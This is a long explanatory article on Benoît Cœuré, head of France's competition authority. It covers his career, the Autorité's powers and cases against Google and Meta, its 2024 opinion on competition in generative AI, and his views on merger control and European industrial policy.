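# Benoît Cœuré on generative AI, big tech and competition enforcement

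## Who Benoît Cœuré is and what his authority can do

Benoît Cœuré is a French economist and former central banker who has led the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), France's independent competition authority, since January 2022. ChatGPT came out ten months after he took the job, and generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, soon took up a good part of his speeches, interviews and parliamentary hearings. He approaches the subject as a competition regulator. Few companies have the chips, data and money needed to build the most capable systems. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do, and they were already powerful in search, online shopping, office software or social media. The Autorité had already spent years on cases against Google and Meta.

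### From central banking to competition

Most of Cœuré's career had little to do with competition law. He started at the national statistics institute and moved in 1995 to the French Treasury, where he ran the agency that manages the state's debt and finished as deputy director general. From 2012 to 2019 he sat on the Executive Board of the European Central Bank, where he oversaw market operations and payment systems.

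Cœuré came to big tech through his work on payments. He headed a G7 working group on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value against ordinary money. When the Autorité de la concurrence (2022) announced his appointment, it listed the emergence of tech giants in financial services among the subjects he had worked on. In late 2019 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves central banks, picked him to run its new Innovation Hub, which helps central banks experiment with financial technology (BIS, 2019). He started in January 2020 on a five-year contract and left after two years.

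President Emmanuel Macron appointed Cœuré president of the Autorité by decree on 20 January 2022, after the economic affairs committees of both houses of parliament approved him. He succeeded Isabelle de Silva, who went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The term is five years under *Article L461-1 of the French Commercial code* (French Business Law), and the Élysée proposed him for a second term in its *Proposition de renouvellement de Benoît Cœuré à la présidence* (2026), dated 4 December.

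He also chairs the Competition Committee of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. The committee, where national officials compare their methods, chose him in October 2024. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Benoît Cœuré designated as Chair of the OECD Competition Committee* (2024), he took over from Frédéric Jenny on 1 January 2025 for a renewable one-year term. The post gives him influence over what competition agencies discuss, but no power over companies.

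### Cases, mergers and opinions

The Autorité's best-known work is punishing anticompetitive conduct. This includes collusion, such as price fixing between competitors, and abuse of dominance, which matters more for big tech. A company may lawfully dominate a market, but it breaks the law if it uses that position to exclude rivals or exploit customers. The Autorité's *Litigation activity* gives examples ranging from exclusivity clauses and tied selling to excessive prices and smear campaigns against newcomers. Apple recently had to pay €150 million for an abuse involving targeted advertising on its iOS devices, according to the Autorité's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

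A case can begin with a complaint from a company, a consumer organisation or the economy minister, or the Autorité de la concurrence can open one itself. A separate investigation service, headed by the General Rapporteur rather than the president, builds the file, and a 17-member board of judges, economists, business people and others then rules on it, according to the Autorité's *Missions*. The full board rarely meets on a case. The president and the four vice-presidents hear many cases as a permanent committee, and smaller divisions hear others.

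The board can fine a company or order it to change its behaviour. It can also accept commitments, which are promises offered by the company that become binding once the board adopts them. In that case, the company avoids both a finding of guilt and a fine. Companies can appeal to the Paris Court of Appeal, but they normally have to pay any fine in the meantime. The Autorité imposed almost €9 billion in fines over its first 15 years (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024).

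In merger review, by contrast, the Autorité examines a deal before it happens. Companies above a certain size must notify the Autorité of a merger or acquisition and wait for clearance, which may come with conditions. In January 2024, for example, it let the pay-television group Canal+ take over the film and series channels of OCS, subject to commitments about Canal+'s future conduct. The Autorité made 266 merger decisions in 2023, according to its *Diner débat avec Benoît Coeuré* (2024), a summary of a debate with Cœuré written for the competition-law journal *Concurrences*.

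The remaining power is to publish opinions. An opinion is a non-binding study of a market or draft law, usually with recommendations. The government, parliamentary committees, trade bodies and consumer groups can ask for one. Since 2009 the Autorité has also been able to start a study on its own initiative, question the industry and publish what it finds. France's contribution to the OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025) counts more than 150 opinions between 2015 and 2024.

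Some of the Autorité de la concurrence's recommendations have influenced policy. In 2016 it found that hearing aid prices were very high and recommended lifting the cap on the number of students training to fit them. According to the Autorité's *Advisory powers*, the government relaxed the cap, from 200 places to 298 within five years, and took up the cost of hearing aids in a wider health reform.

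### What Paris decides and what Brussels decides

Antitrust is the enforcement of rules against cartels and abuses, case by case and after the fact. France shares this responsibility with the European Commission. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and Article 102 prohibits abuse of dominance. Under an EU regulation of 2002, national authorities apply both articles alongside their own law. In the March 2024 debate, Cœuré said that national authorities make 90% of the decisions under the two articles. They coordinate with the Commission through a network. The Commission handles mergers with a European dimension, though it refers some of them back to France.

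Only the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Unlike antitrust law, the DMA is ex ante regulation, meaning that its rules bind certain companies without anyone first having to prove an abuse. The Commission designates these companies as gatekeepers because other businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. For instance, the DMA requires the main advertising platforms to give free access to the data needed to check independently whether the adverts they sell appeared. To get the same result under antitrust law, an authority would have to show that a particular platform was dominant and that its refusal to share the data was an abuse.

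In *Le problème à trois corps*, a speech given at France's Cour de cassation in September 2026 and published by the Autorité de la concurrence, Cœuré pointed out that the same practice by a gatekeeper can fall under the DMA and, if the company is also dominant, under competition law. He cited Google's handling of personal data. The DMA could cover it for Google Search, which the Commission had designated, while the German authority used German competition law for services outside the designation, such as Gmail. He said national authorities and the Commission should choose the tool case by case, according to how fast they need to act and which remedy would work. That leaves the Autorité plenty of room to act, but it cannot write DMA obligations for AI companies or decide which companies are gatekeepers.

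### How companies build and use AI models

Cœuré's argument about AI depends on who controls the things needed to make it. Most generative AI products run on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that companies can adapt to many uses.

The developer first trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, and often images, audio or computer code as well, fed through in small pieces. For text, the model predicts what follows each piece, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, of which there may be hundreds of billions. After many repetitions, the predictions become good enough for the model to write, translate or program. Training requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, plus electricity, engineers who know how to keep such a run going, and a great deal of money up front. Graphics cards, originally built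 for video games, suit the job. A company that does not own the chips can rent them through the cloud, which means using someone else's data centre over the internet.

The developer then adapts the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as model answers written by experts, ratings of good and bad replies, or a customer's own files. An insurer might adapt a model using its past claims. Adaptation usually takes far less computing power than the first stage, and is more often limited by a shortage of the right data and of people who know how to use it.

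The last stage is use, which is ongoing. Each time someone asks a question, the model has to run on a chip, so computing and electricity costs grow with the number of users. A provider also needs a way to reach users, which gives an advantage to companies that already own a search engine or a phone system.

Cœuré (2024) discussed most of these inputs (computing power, data, skilled staff and funding) in *Artificial intelligence*, a speech that March to a meeting on insurance regulation in Basel. He distinguished three kinds of data: open collections such as Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), material that developers take directly from news sites and social networks, and data that a company owns or buys. The distinction matters for competition because a start-up can download Common Crawl but not a social network's private records.

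### The cases he brought to the AI debate

The Autorité's experience with Google and Meta came largely from online advertising. Its main decision against Google dates from June 2021, half a year before Cœuré arrived. News publishers had complained about Google's ad server, the software a website uses to manage its advertising space, and its sales platform, which auctions that space to advertisers. Publishers typically use one ad server and several competing sales platforms, so the ad server can favour one of them.

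In *Decision 21-D-11 of June 07, 2021*, the Autorité de la concurrence (2021) found that Google's ad server passed information about rival platforms' offers to Google's own sales platform, which used it to adjust its bids and commission and win more auctions. The sales platform also worked only partly with competing ad servers, which gave publishers a reason to stay with Google's. Google did not contest the facts. It paid €220 million and committed for three years to stop using rivals' prices in this way and to make its products work better with theirs. The decision rests on both French law and Article 102.

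In June 2022, the Autorité, now under Cœuré, made binding Meta's commitments on online advertising, and within a week it did the same with Google's commitments on paying news publishers (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *Main developments in competition law and policy 2022 France*, 2023).

A second Meta case shows what the Autorité can do quickly. Adloox, a small French company, checked for advertisers whether people had seen their adverts and whether the adverts had appeared next to unsuitable content. To do this on Facebook and Instagram, it needed data that Meta shared only with partners it had invited. Adloox asked to become a partner, directly or through clients, from 2016 to 2022, but Meta never let it in, although it accepted comparable firms. Adloox complained to the Autorité in October 2022.

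The following May the Autorité ordered interim measures, which stop suspected harmful conduct while the case continues. French law allows them where a practice threatens serious and immediate harm to a sector, to consumers or to the complainant. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Online ad verification*, Meta's behaviour met that test because Adloox could have lost its place in the market before the investigation ended. Meta had two months to publish objective and non-discriminatory criteria for access. The order did not guarantee Adloox access or settle whether Meta had broken the law. Investigators later sent Meta a formal objection, and Verdict noted that there was still no finding of guilt.

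Interim measures usually take three or four months from the complaint, compared with years for a full decision. Cœuré said in the March 2024 debate that the Autorité was the only authority in Europe to use them regularly, and it has continued to do so. In July 2026 it ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with French publishers and news agencies over payment for their content, as Clubic's *Droits voisins* (2026) reported.

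The 2023 cloud study differs in that it accused nobody. The Autorité opened it on its own initiative in 2022 and adopted it on 29 June 2023. It examined practices including cloud credits, the free computing time that large providers offer to start-ups, and egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out. Either can make it hard for a company to leave its first provider. The study was not about generative AI, but Cœuré told his Basel audience that the Autorité could build on it, because developers need the cloud to train and run their models.

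In the same speech, Cœuré conceded that competition authorities had often acted too late against the platforms of the 2010s and had failed to stop most of those markets from tipping, or swinging almost entirely to one company. The Google advertising case fits his description quite well. By the time Google was fined, it had used the practices to enlarge an already considerable market share.

### His words and the authority's acts

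A statement by Benoît Cœuré, France's competition chief, usually doesn't mean that France has decided anything. Only a decision binds a company. The board adopts it after hearing both sides, the company can challenge it in court, and ignoring an order or a commitment can lead to a further fine. An opinion also comes from the board, so it represents the institution's collective view, but it contains only recommendations. Companies still have reason to read it, because it shows which practices the Autorité is likely to find suspect.

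Cœuré speaks for himself in speeches and interviews. In remarks on AI in April 2024, he said the views were his alone. In Basel the month before, he had spoken of what "we" were doing at the Autorité, but he called the worries about AI preliminary, and the board did not adopt its opinion on generative AI until that summer. Forewords to annual reports are harder to classify because he signs them but the Autorité publishes them.

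His words are still useful evidence of where the Autorité may go next, because he takes part in its decisions and speaks for it in public. In an abuse case, though, he is one member of a panel judging a file prepared by others. He has more freedom on mergers. The Autorité de la concurrence's *The Board* explains that the president, or a vice-president he chooses, can rule on a merger alone.

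## Warnings about big tech's control of AI, 2024 to 2025

Cœuré began his Basel speech of 19 March 2024 by imagining a 2030 in which competition policy had failed to keep up with AI. He said the scenario was not like *Terminator* but was "scary enough". In it, a few tech giants run the market for AI-based insurance services. Small insurers cannot change supplier because the systems do not work together, so they pay too much for services that improve slowly, and they also hand over their data and decisions.

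He gave no evidence that insurance was heading that way. He argued instead from a comparison with the platforms of the 2010s and from the reasons enforcers had been slow to deal with them. He said that search engines, online shops and social networks were changing fast, and that officials needed time to understand markets in which each new user makes a service more attractive to the next. The European Commission's record fines on Google began only in 2017, with its decision on Google Shopping.

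Cœuré thought generative AI had a worse starting point. The innovators of the early 2000s had been students working in basements, whereas the AI sector was already "very concentrated around a few incumbents with strong market power", and companies in it had repeatedly broken competition law. He expected to see methods he knew from other digital markets, such as exclusive contracts, product tying, and platforms that favour their owner's services. He was also concerned about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's recent partnership with the French start-up Mistral AI. Competition authorities had not examined the substance of most of these deals.

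Cœuré's description of the sector fits inputs such as cloud computing better than it fits the models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already leading cloud providers, but OpenAI, which set off the boom with ChatGPT, was a start-up. It did depend on Microsoft for funding, and this kind of dependence was a large part of his worry.

### Why size helps

Cœuré set out the economic argument two weeks later in Brussels, where he commented on a paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% and GDP by slightly more than 1%, while economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in global GDP. Cœuré (2024), in *“The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI” by Daron Acemoglu*, called the low estimate reasonable and argued that weak competition could push it lower still. He said the gains would arrive only if AI companies kept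 innovating and businesses across the economy adopted the technology, and a few powerful suppliers could hinder both.

Cœuré started from the inputs to generative AI, which are costly and which big tech companies already partly held. He considered this unusual because incumbents rarely control a potentially disruptive invention so early.

They also benefit from increasing returns to scale, so a company's cost per use falls, or its product improves, as it grows. Cœuré named several causes. Chips and data storage require heavy investment before the first sale. Cloud and AI marketplaces become more valuable as they offer more, and many services improve as more people join. Developers also learn by doing, an idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow, as they train models on ever larger collections of data.

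On the first of these causes, Cœuré cited a public estimate that Google's Gemini model had cost more than $600 million to train. If a company spends $600 million training a model and people use it one billion times, each use has to recover 60 cents of the training cost. If people use it 100 billion times, the figure drops to 0.6 cents. A newcomer with the smaller audience has to recover a hundred times as much per use, even if its model is just as good. Google can offer its model to people who already use its search engine and phones, so it has a much better chance of reaching 100 billion uses.

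This arithmetic ignores the cost of running the model. In its *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024), the Autorité de la concurrence says that the cost of one more use is negligible for most digital services but not for generative AI. If each use cost one cent to run (an invented figure), the larger company would pay 1.6 cents per use and the newcomer 61 cents. The newcomer would still be far behind, but further growth would bring the larger company little, since its cost per use would still be 1.06 cents at a trillion uses. At 100 billion uses, it would already spend $1 billion on running the model, more than it spent on training.

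Running costs therefore limit how much a company can save through size alone, but they also make cheap computing more important. The Autorité saw an advantage for large companies here too, since bigger data centres spend less per unit on cooling, labour and security.

Cœuré saw two kinds of abuse that could follow, exclusion and exploitation. A company that controls the inputs could keep other developers out of the market for language models, or it could use its position to get more out of customers, for example by bundling AI with other services. He called the cloud market a cautionary tale. He also mentioned dangers to democracy, including the manipulation of elections and companies gaining influence over their own regulators, but did not say how these would happen.

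He was cautiously more hopeful about the downstream markets, where companies use models to provide services. Running a model costs much less than training one, so a business can enter without spending $600 million. Hospitals and factories also need different things from AI, and each can adapt a model with its own records, which a developer that trained on the whole web does not have. Sector-specific rules make it even harder for one company to serve every sector.

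Cœuré saw no major obstacle at the time to using several AI services side by side, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini. But he worried that suppliers would later make switching expensive, or that big tech companies would use their strength in AI to expand into other markets.

### The Google fine

On 15 March 2024, four days before the Basel speech, the Autorité de la concurrence decided its first dispute involving generative AI, fining Google €250 million for breaching its commitments to news publishers and agencies. According to the Autorité's *Competition & AI*, Google had used press content to train Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, without first telling the publishers and agencies. They also could not opt out without affecting their visibility on Google's other services.

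For competition, the lack of a real choice matters more than the lack of notice. A newspaper that relies on Google for readers can hardly risk disappearing from its search results, and an AI start-up without a search engine doesn't have that power over newspapers. But the decision does not establish that Google shut other AI developers out of the market. The Autorité fined Google for breaking its promises, and the training of Bard was only one of the reasons. In its opinion that June, the Autorité wrote that competition law could "in principle" treat the unauthorised use of publishers' content as an exploitative abuse.

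### What the Autorité found in June 2024

The board adopted its opinion on generative AI on 28 June 2024, after a consultation that drew responses from about 40 parties and ten associations. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) had said in advance that it would look first at the role of large companies upstream, where developers obtain chips, data, money and staff. The opinion covered the markets for finished AI services only briefly. It is therefore good evidence about the inputs, but not about whether the upstream risks are worse than those closer to the customer.

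The Autorité de la concurrence's press release *Generative artificial intelligence* describes high barriers to building a foundation model. One respondent said a state-of-the-art model with around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) required 1,000 to 2,000 graphics processors for a few weeks. These chips were expensive and, since 2023, often in short supply, and most developers had to rent them through the cloud. Companies in the sector raised over $22 billion in 2023, up from about $4 billion in 2022, according to the press release.

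The largest digital companies could overcome these barriers more easily. They bought chips in bulk, and most were also designing their own. Google could train on YouTube videos and had agreed to pay $60 million a year for data from the discussion site Reddit. Popular services also bring in user feedback, which helps the developer improve the next model. The Autorité singled out Microsoft and Google, which controlled most access to the inputs and were adding AI to products such as Word and Gmail. It feared that companies could favour their own AI by building it into products people already had, especially smartphones.

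OpenAI's licensing deals with press publishers do not fit this pattern so well. As far as the Autorité knew, OpenAI was the only AI company that had signed such deals, including one with News Corp worth almost $250 million over five years. A start-up could evidently buy data on a large scale if it had enough money.

The Autorité also looked at what might lower the barriers. Researchers at CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, had trained a model called CroissantLLM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that is free for those who contribute to open science. New techniques were reducing the computing power needed for training, and some models were small enough to run on a phone.

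Open models also help, to a limited extent. Many developers publish their models' weights (the parameters after training), which lets others adapt the models or run them themselves. The weights are of little help in training a comparable model from scratch, which also requires the code and the training data.

Most of the recommendations required no new law. The Autorité supported opening public supercomputers to private companies for a fee, and it wanted large companies to disclose more about their minority investments in start-ups. It also asked the European Commission to consider using the DMA for cloud services that offer access to AI models.

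The board was more careful than Cœuré had been in Basel, where he had called the sector already very concentrated. The board saw conditions that could lead to strong concentration, but thought it too early to define the markets or say for certain which companies had market power. Cœuré was blunter on the day of the opinion, when he told *Le Figaro* that the industry could become "the antitrust museum of horrors if left unchecked", in the English version that the Autorité published. He probably had in mind mostly familiar practices, such as tied selling, self-preferencing and restrictions on access to data, which had all appeared in digital markets before and which the Autorité expected to return with AI.

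### From Rome to energy

Cœuré met Acemoglu again on 30 September 2024, in a webinar on generative AI, innovation and competition. The third speaker was Charles Gorintin, co-founder of the French health insurer Alan, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Watch the replay of our @Echelle webinar on generative AI*. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, gave the opening address.

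Vestager (2024), in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, also feared that AI markets could tip, but she was less critical of the partnerships that worried Cœuré. She considered them good for competition in principle, because they give small developers what they need to build AI systems, and saw exclusive rights as the main danger. The Commission had concluded that summer that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

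A few days later, on 3 and 4 October, Cœuré joined the other G7 competition authorities in Rome. Their agenda included control of AI inputs, deals between tech giants and start-ups, and the risk that pricing algorithms might help competitors collude (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). They adopted a joint communiqué on protecting competition in AI. The other authorities clearly shared Cœuré's diagnosis, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because they had been comparing notes all year. France held a competition summit on AI inputs in December 2026, during its G7 presidency (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

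Most of the companies Cœuré was warning about were American, which became delicate when trade tensions rose in 2025. In April, Cœuré (2025) said in *34th Annual International Bar Association Communications and Competition Law Conference* that enforcement did not depend on a company's nationality and should stay out of the trade war. Europe had other instruments, such as anti-dumping duties, to deal with unfair behaviour by foreign countries.

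Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had meanwhile tested the argument about costs, because they rivalled leading American ones while reportedly using far less computing power. At the Paris AI summit's business day on 11 February 2025, Cœuré welcomed this as a sign that AI did not have to become an endless race for size. The Autorité recorded that he did not accept it as a reason to wait, because intervention comes too late once a market has irreversibly tipped.

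Two weeks later, in *Financial regulation and competition law & policy*, Cœuré (2025) told a Hong Kong audience that industrial policy should promote infrastructure that makes it easier to enter a market, such as access to public supercomputers for AI start-ups. Such access would give newcomers another source of computing power without anyone having to prove an abuse by the existing suppliers.

Cœuré said the Autorité would keep examining the energy used to train models, according to MLex's *AI to remain on French antitrust radar, Cœuré says*. The Autorité's 2024 opinion had briefly discussed energy, citing Microsoft's deal with the nuclear fusion company Helion and suggesting that such agreements could lower costs, especially for the largest companies.

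Its plan for 2025 had two parts, with opposite implications for competition. AI's demand for electricity could favour companies rich enough to secure their own supply. But developers also have a commercial reason to build models that use fewer resources, which would make it cheaper for newcomers to enter the market. Developers might also compete on how little energy their models need.

### Evidence and objections

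Google's treatment of the publishers was the only harm described in the 2024 opinion that the Autorité had established in a decision against a company. It had also found that cloud providers were offering AI start-ups particularly generous credits and making it technically difficult to leave, but it had not ruled that this was illegal. It relied on statements from several respondents for the claim that large companies misuse privacy rules to withhold user data. Almost none of the respondents expressed specific concern about collusion, though the Autorité advised vigilance there as well.

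The Autorité was investigating Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its investigators had raided the graphics card sector in September 2023, and in July 2024 Cœuré told Reuters that Nvidia would face charges "if the investigation is fruitful", according to The Decoder's *French competition authority confirms ongoing investigation into chipmaker Nvidia* (2024). His statement confirmed that Nvidia was under suspicion but did not establish that it had caused harm.

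Some economists doubt the theory itself, especially where it concerns data. In comments to Japan's competition authority, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2024), a US think tank, recalled that people had often called Google's "data monopoly" unassailable, and argued that such data effects were unlikely to matter much in generative AI. It also objected that AI is not a single market, so an authority has to define the relevant market before assessing harm.

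The tech giants also told the Autorité that developers can find large quantities of data on the open web. The Autorité replied that this data was becoming harder to use, and that AI companies would hardly be paying publishers if free material were enough. It added that even if developers had the same data, the giants would still have more computing power and experience. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend much less on data and more on computing power.

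Cœuré was less certain about data than his Basel speech might suggest. In his comments on Acemoglu, he accepted that it is hard to say whether companies' use of data makes markets more or less competitive. He also wanted better research on how much the quantity of training data matters compared with its quality, and on whether artificial data could replace some of it.

Later developments partly support both sides. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the AI agents sector by July 2026, the kind of concentration Cœuré had feared. But OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups, without a search engine or a social network to supply them with data, so the incumbents' head start did not keep them out, though they entered with the help of large investments from the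 tech giants.

Those investments make it hard for competition authorities to decide when to step in. If a tipped market cannot be put right, as Cœuré believes, waiting for proof could do great harm. But blocking a partnership too early may deprive a start-up of the money and computing power it needs to challenge the incumbents.

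## Mistral AI, European champions and merger control, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that three researchers had founded ten months earlier. Mistral also gained access to computing power on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and began selling its models there. The deal drew attention because Mistral was the best-known European developer of foundation models and now had ties to OpenAI's main backer.

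A month later, in Basel, Cœuré listed the deal among AI deals that had gone largely unreviewed. He did not accuse Microsoft of anything, and he seems to have said little else about Mistral by name. His position is clearer from his general remarks about mergers and European companies.

In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral. It decided in May that it had no power to investigate, because Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral. The European Commission said it would analyse the agreement, but no formal merger review followed. Neither authority ruled on the partnership's effect on competition.

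### How a deal escapes merger control

French and EU merger control covers deals that give one company control of another, meaning decisive influence over its strategy, for instance through a majority of votes or a veto over the budget. A small shareholding combined with a cloud contract normally does not give control, even if the start-up could hardly work without the cloud service. British law requires only material influence, a lower threshold.

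Even a full takeover can escape review if the companies' sales are too low. France raised its thresholds on 1 September 2026. A deal is now subject to review if the companies' combined worldwide sales exceed €250 million, up from €150 million, and at least two of them each sell more than €80 million in France, up from €50 million. Lower thresholds apply to retailers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Adoption of the Economic Life Simplification Bill* (2026), inflation and growth had brought more and more harmless deals above the old thresholds, and notifications rose by 59% between 2010 and 2025. The Autorité expected the change to cut notifications by 20–30%.

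Sales are a poor guide to an AI start-up's importance, because it may have a promising model long before it has many customers. If Google bought a French developer with €20 million of sales in France, the companies would not have to notify the deal to the Autorité, because the developer would fail the French sales test even though Google would pass it easily.

Mistral has probably outgrown this gap. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, with about 30% of its sales in France (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026). At that size, Mistral would have about €300 million in French sales, and Microsoft could not buy it without a merger review, most likely by the Commission.

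### What authorities can do about smaller deals

In the March 2024 debate, Cœuré said he would first use the ordinary procedure under the EU merger regulation, according to the summary on the Autorité de la concurrence's website. If a deal is too small for that, a national authority can try to refer it to the Commission under Article 22 of the regulation. If that fails and the deal strengthens a dominant position, the authority can bring an abuse case afterwards.

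Article 22 lets a country ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the EU thresholds but threatens competition there. From 2021, the Commission accepted requests even from countries that had no power to review the deal. France supported this approach in the case of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that was buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests. In September 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept requests from countries without that power. Cœuré said in Budapest the next month that authorities would have to "be creative again" to catch problematic digital mergers (Autorité de la concurrence, *50th European Competition Day*, 2024).

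The Autorité could still challenge small acquisitions as an abuse of dominance. In its Towercast judgment of March 2023, the EU Court of Justice had held that a dominant company can break Article 102 by buying a rival, even if the purchase was too small for merger control. The Autorité first applied the judgment in November 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Increased merger control notification thresholds in France* (2026). It penalised Doctolib, a platform for booking medical appointments, for buying its competitor MonDocteur.

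Doctolib had bought MonDocteur in 2018, and after seven years an authority can hardly bring back a lost competitor. The method also works only against a buyer that is already dominant. Dominance would be difficult to prove in much of generative AI, where the Autorité said in 2024 that it was too early to define the markets. Cœuré also acknowledged in the March 2024 debate that the method leaves companies uncertain whether a completed deal is legally safe.

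He therefore wants a call-in power, which would let the Autorité review selected deals below the thresholds before they do damage. It could also allow the Autorité to refer such deals to the European Commission again under Article 22. Italy has such a power and used it in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps companies share AI chips. The Commission cleared the deal.

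The Autorité consulted the public on a call-in power in January 2025, but nobody had tabled a bill by June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *France raises merger control thresholds* (2026). Companies worry that such a power would leave them unsure which deals were safe. At a seminar with the economist Jean Tirole in February 2026, Cœuré tried to reassure them by pointing out that the Autorité had blocked only two of the 3,850 deals it had examined since its creation (Direction générale du Trésor, *Quel avenir pour la politique de la concurrence*, 2026).

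Parliament raised the merger notification thresholds without giving the Autorité de la concurrence the power to review deals below them, and within a month the Autorité lost jurisdiction over a difficult case. The American concert group Live Nation was buying Plénitude Arena near Paris, Europe's largest indoor venue. The Autorité's staff had spent months on the deal and had not ruled out harm to competition when Live Nation withdrew its notification because the sale fell below the new thresholds. In *Acquisition de Plénitude Arena par Live Nation* (2026), the Autorité could promise only to remain vigilant. A large technology company could likewise buy a small AI developer without review.

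### Why he doubts that mergers create champions

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that merger control stops European companies from growing large enough to compete with American and Chinese rivals. This criticism grew after the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019. It gained weight in September 2024 with a report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

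Cœuré answered in Budapest that companies have to become competitive at home before they can succeed abroad, and that pressure from rivals makes them competitive. He called competition policy and industrial policy "joined at the hip". He agreed with Draghi that Europe needed a more active industrial policy, but did not think it had to accept weaker competition in return.

Cœuré mainly blames Europe's lack of large companies on its divided market. In telecoms, banking and energy, each member state keeps its own rules. If two telecoms groups from different countries merge, they may still end up running two separate businesses under two regulators. Cœuré (2024) wrote in *Europe in a fragmented global economy*, a paper for the Robert Schuman Foundation, that Europe had designed the single market with goods in mind, although services now make up 65% of its GDP.

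Funding is another obstacle. According to the paper, European companies depend heavily on bank loans, and four-fifths of this lending is domestic. Banks want collateral, which companies developing new technology often lack. Cœuré wrote that Europe urgently needed a unified capital market if it wanted European money to fund the AI revolution.

Some companies agree with him about the rules. Qonto, a French financial company that hopes to become a European champion, has bought other companies without reaching the merger thresholds. Its legal director, Alexia Delahousse, told Delaunay and Portmann (*Concurrence vs. souveraineté*, 2026) that differences between national rules were holding it back, rather than competition law. The Autorité's figures also suggest that French merger control is a small obstacle, since it cleared 324 of 328 deals without conditions in 2025. Those figures leave out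 the largest European mergers, which the European Commission reviews, and deals that companies never attempted.

Tirole added at the February seminar that economists have trouble showing that size causes good performance, since successful companies tend to grow. Switzerland and Taiwan have produced champions despite their small home markets. But a participant objected that a merger can help innovation where capital markets are incomplete. Cœuré himself has said that Europe's are incomplete. He replied that the Autorité judges each case separately, which is sensible but leaves open how often the objection would apply to AI companies.

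Cœuré makes a similar case about sovereignty in his foreword to the Autorité de la concurrence's annual report for 2025, *Anticiper les nouveaux équilibres* (2026), arguing that competition makes an economy less dependent on any one supplier. In AI, he wants to prevent a few owners of computing power, data and other inputs from making everyone else depend on them. A European monopoly would remove some of the political risk of relying on American companies, but its customers would still have no other supplier.

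Politicians often use "sovereignty" more broadly, to mean things like keeping a strategic industry in Europe even if customers pay more. Hirst (2025) reports in *EU strategic autonomy needs political clarity, France's Cœuré says* that Cœuré asked them to say what they wanted. He doesn't think an unelected authority should choose between lower prices and national security. In France, the economy minister can already take over a merger case and approve the deal on public-interest grounds. The Autorité de la concurrence's *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence* (2026) records that Cœuré repeated in Bonn in November 2026 that only elected politicians could decide such trade-offs.

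### The industrial policy he accepts

Cœuré does not object to governments spending money on industry, but he cares where the money comes from and who can benefit. By the end of 2023, the Commission had approved about €750 billion of national aid under temporary crisis rules, though countries had spent only a fifth of it. He wrote in the Schuman paper that only countries with healthy public finances, such as Germany, or a "prodigal" approach to them, such as France, could afford this kind of policy. They might also use it to build local champions at the expense of the single market.

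His alternative is permanent joint EU funding, modelled on the recovery fund that member states set up after the pandemic. At the February seminar he also called for better access to risk capital and said that public orders had helped innovation in defence and space. To deal with unfair foreign competition, he pointed to public purchasing and the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, and did not want merger control used for this purpose.

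### Counting the benefits of mergers

Option Finance interviewed Cœuré in autumn 2026, after the new thresholds took effect. The Autorité was preparing to revise its merger doctrine so that it would consider a deal's possible economic benefits along with its effects on competition. Cœuré asked companies to document those benefits well enough for the Autorité to weigh them from the first phase of a review, which normally lasts 25 working days.

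French merger law already lets companies argue that a deal will make them more efficient, but they must quantify the gain, show that it requires the merger, and show that consumers will benefit. If two AI companies expected to save €10 million a year by sharing a data centre, for example, the Autorité would ask whether they could share it without merging and how much of the saving would reach their customers. Companies often present this evidence late, during the in-depth second phase, or not at all because they expect the Autorité to ignore it. Cœuré admitted in February that the lack of detailed case law made such gains harder to take into account.

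The revision mostly applies what Cœuré had already said in Budapest, that merger law allowed authorities to consider innovation and efficiency and that they should do so more actively. But his tone has changed a little. In Budapest he rejected the idea that Europe needed just the right amount of competition, whereas the interview's headline quotes him calling for the right balance between competition and competitiveness. Dropping the Autorité's requirement that consumers benefit would be a bigger change.

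Cœuré remains hard to persuade. In January 2026 he complained that companies were "throwing words such as innovation, investment, resilience, at enforcers" to see what would happen (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *France's Coeuré calls for clarity on innovation, resilience in EU merger rules*). In June he said the sale of the French telecoms operator SFR to its three main rivals, for more than €20 billion, was not a foregone conclusion (Boursorama, 2026, *Rachat de SFR*).

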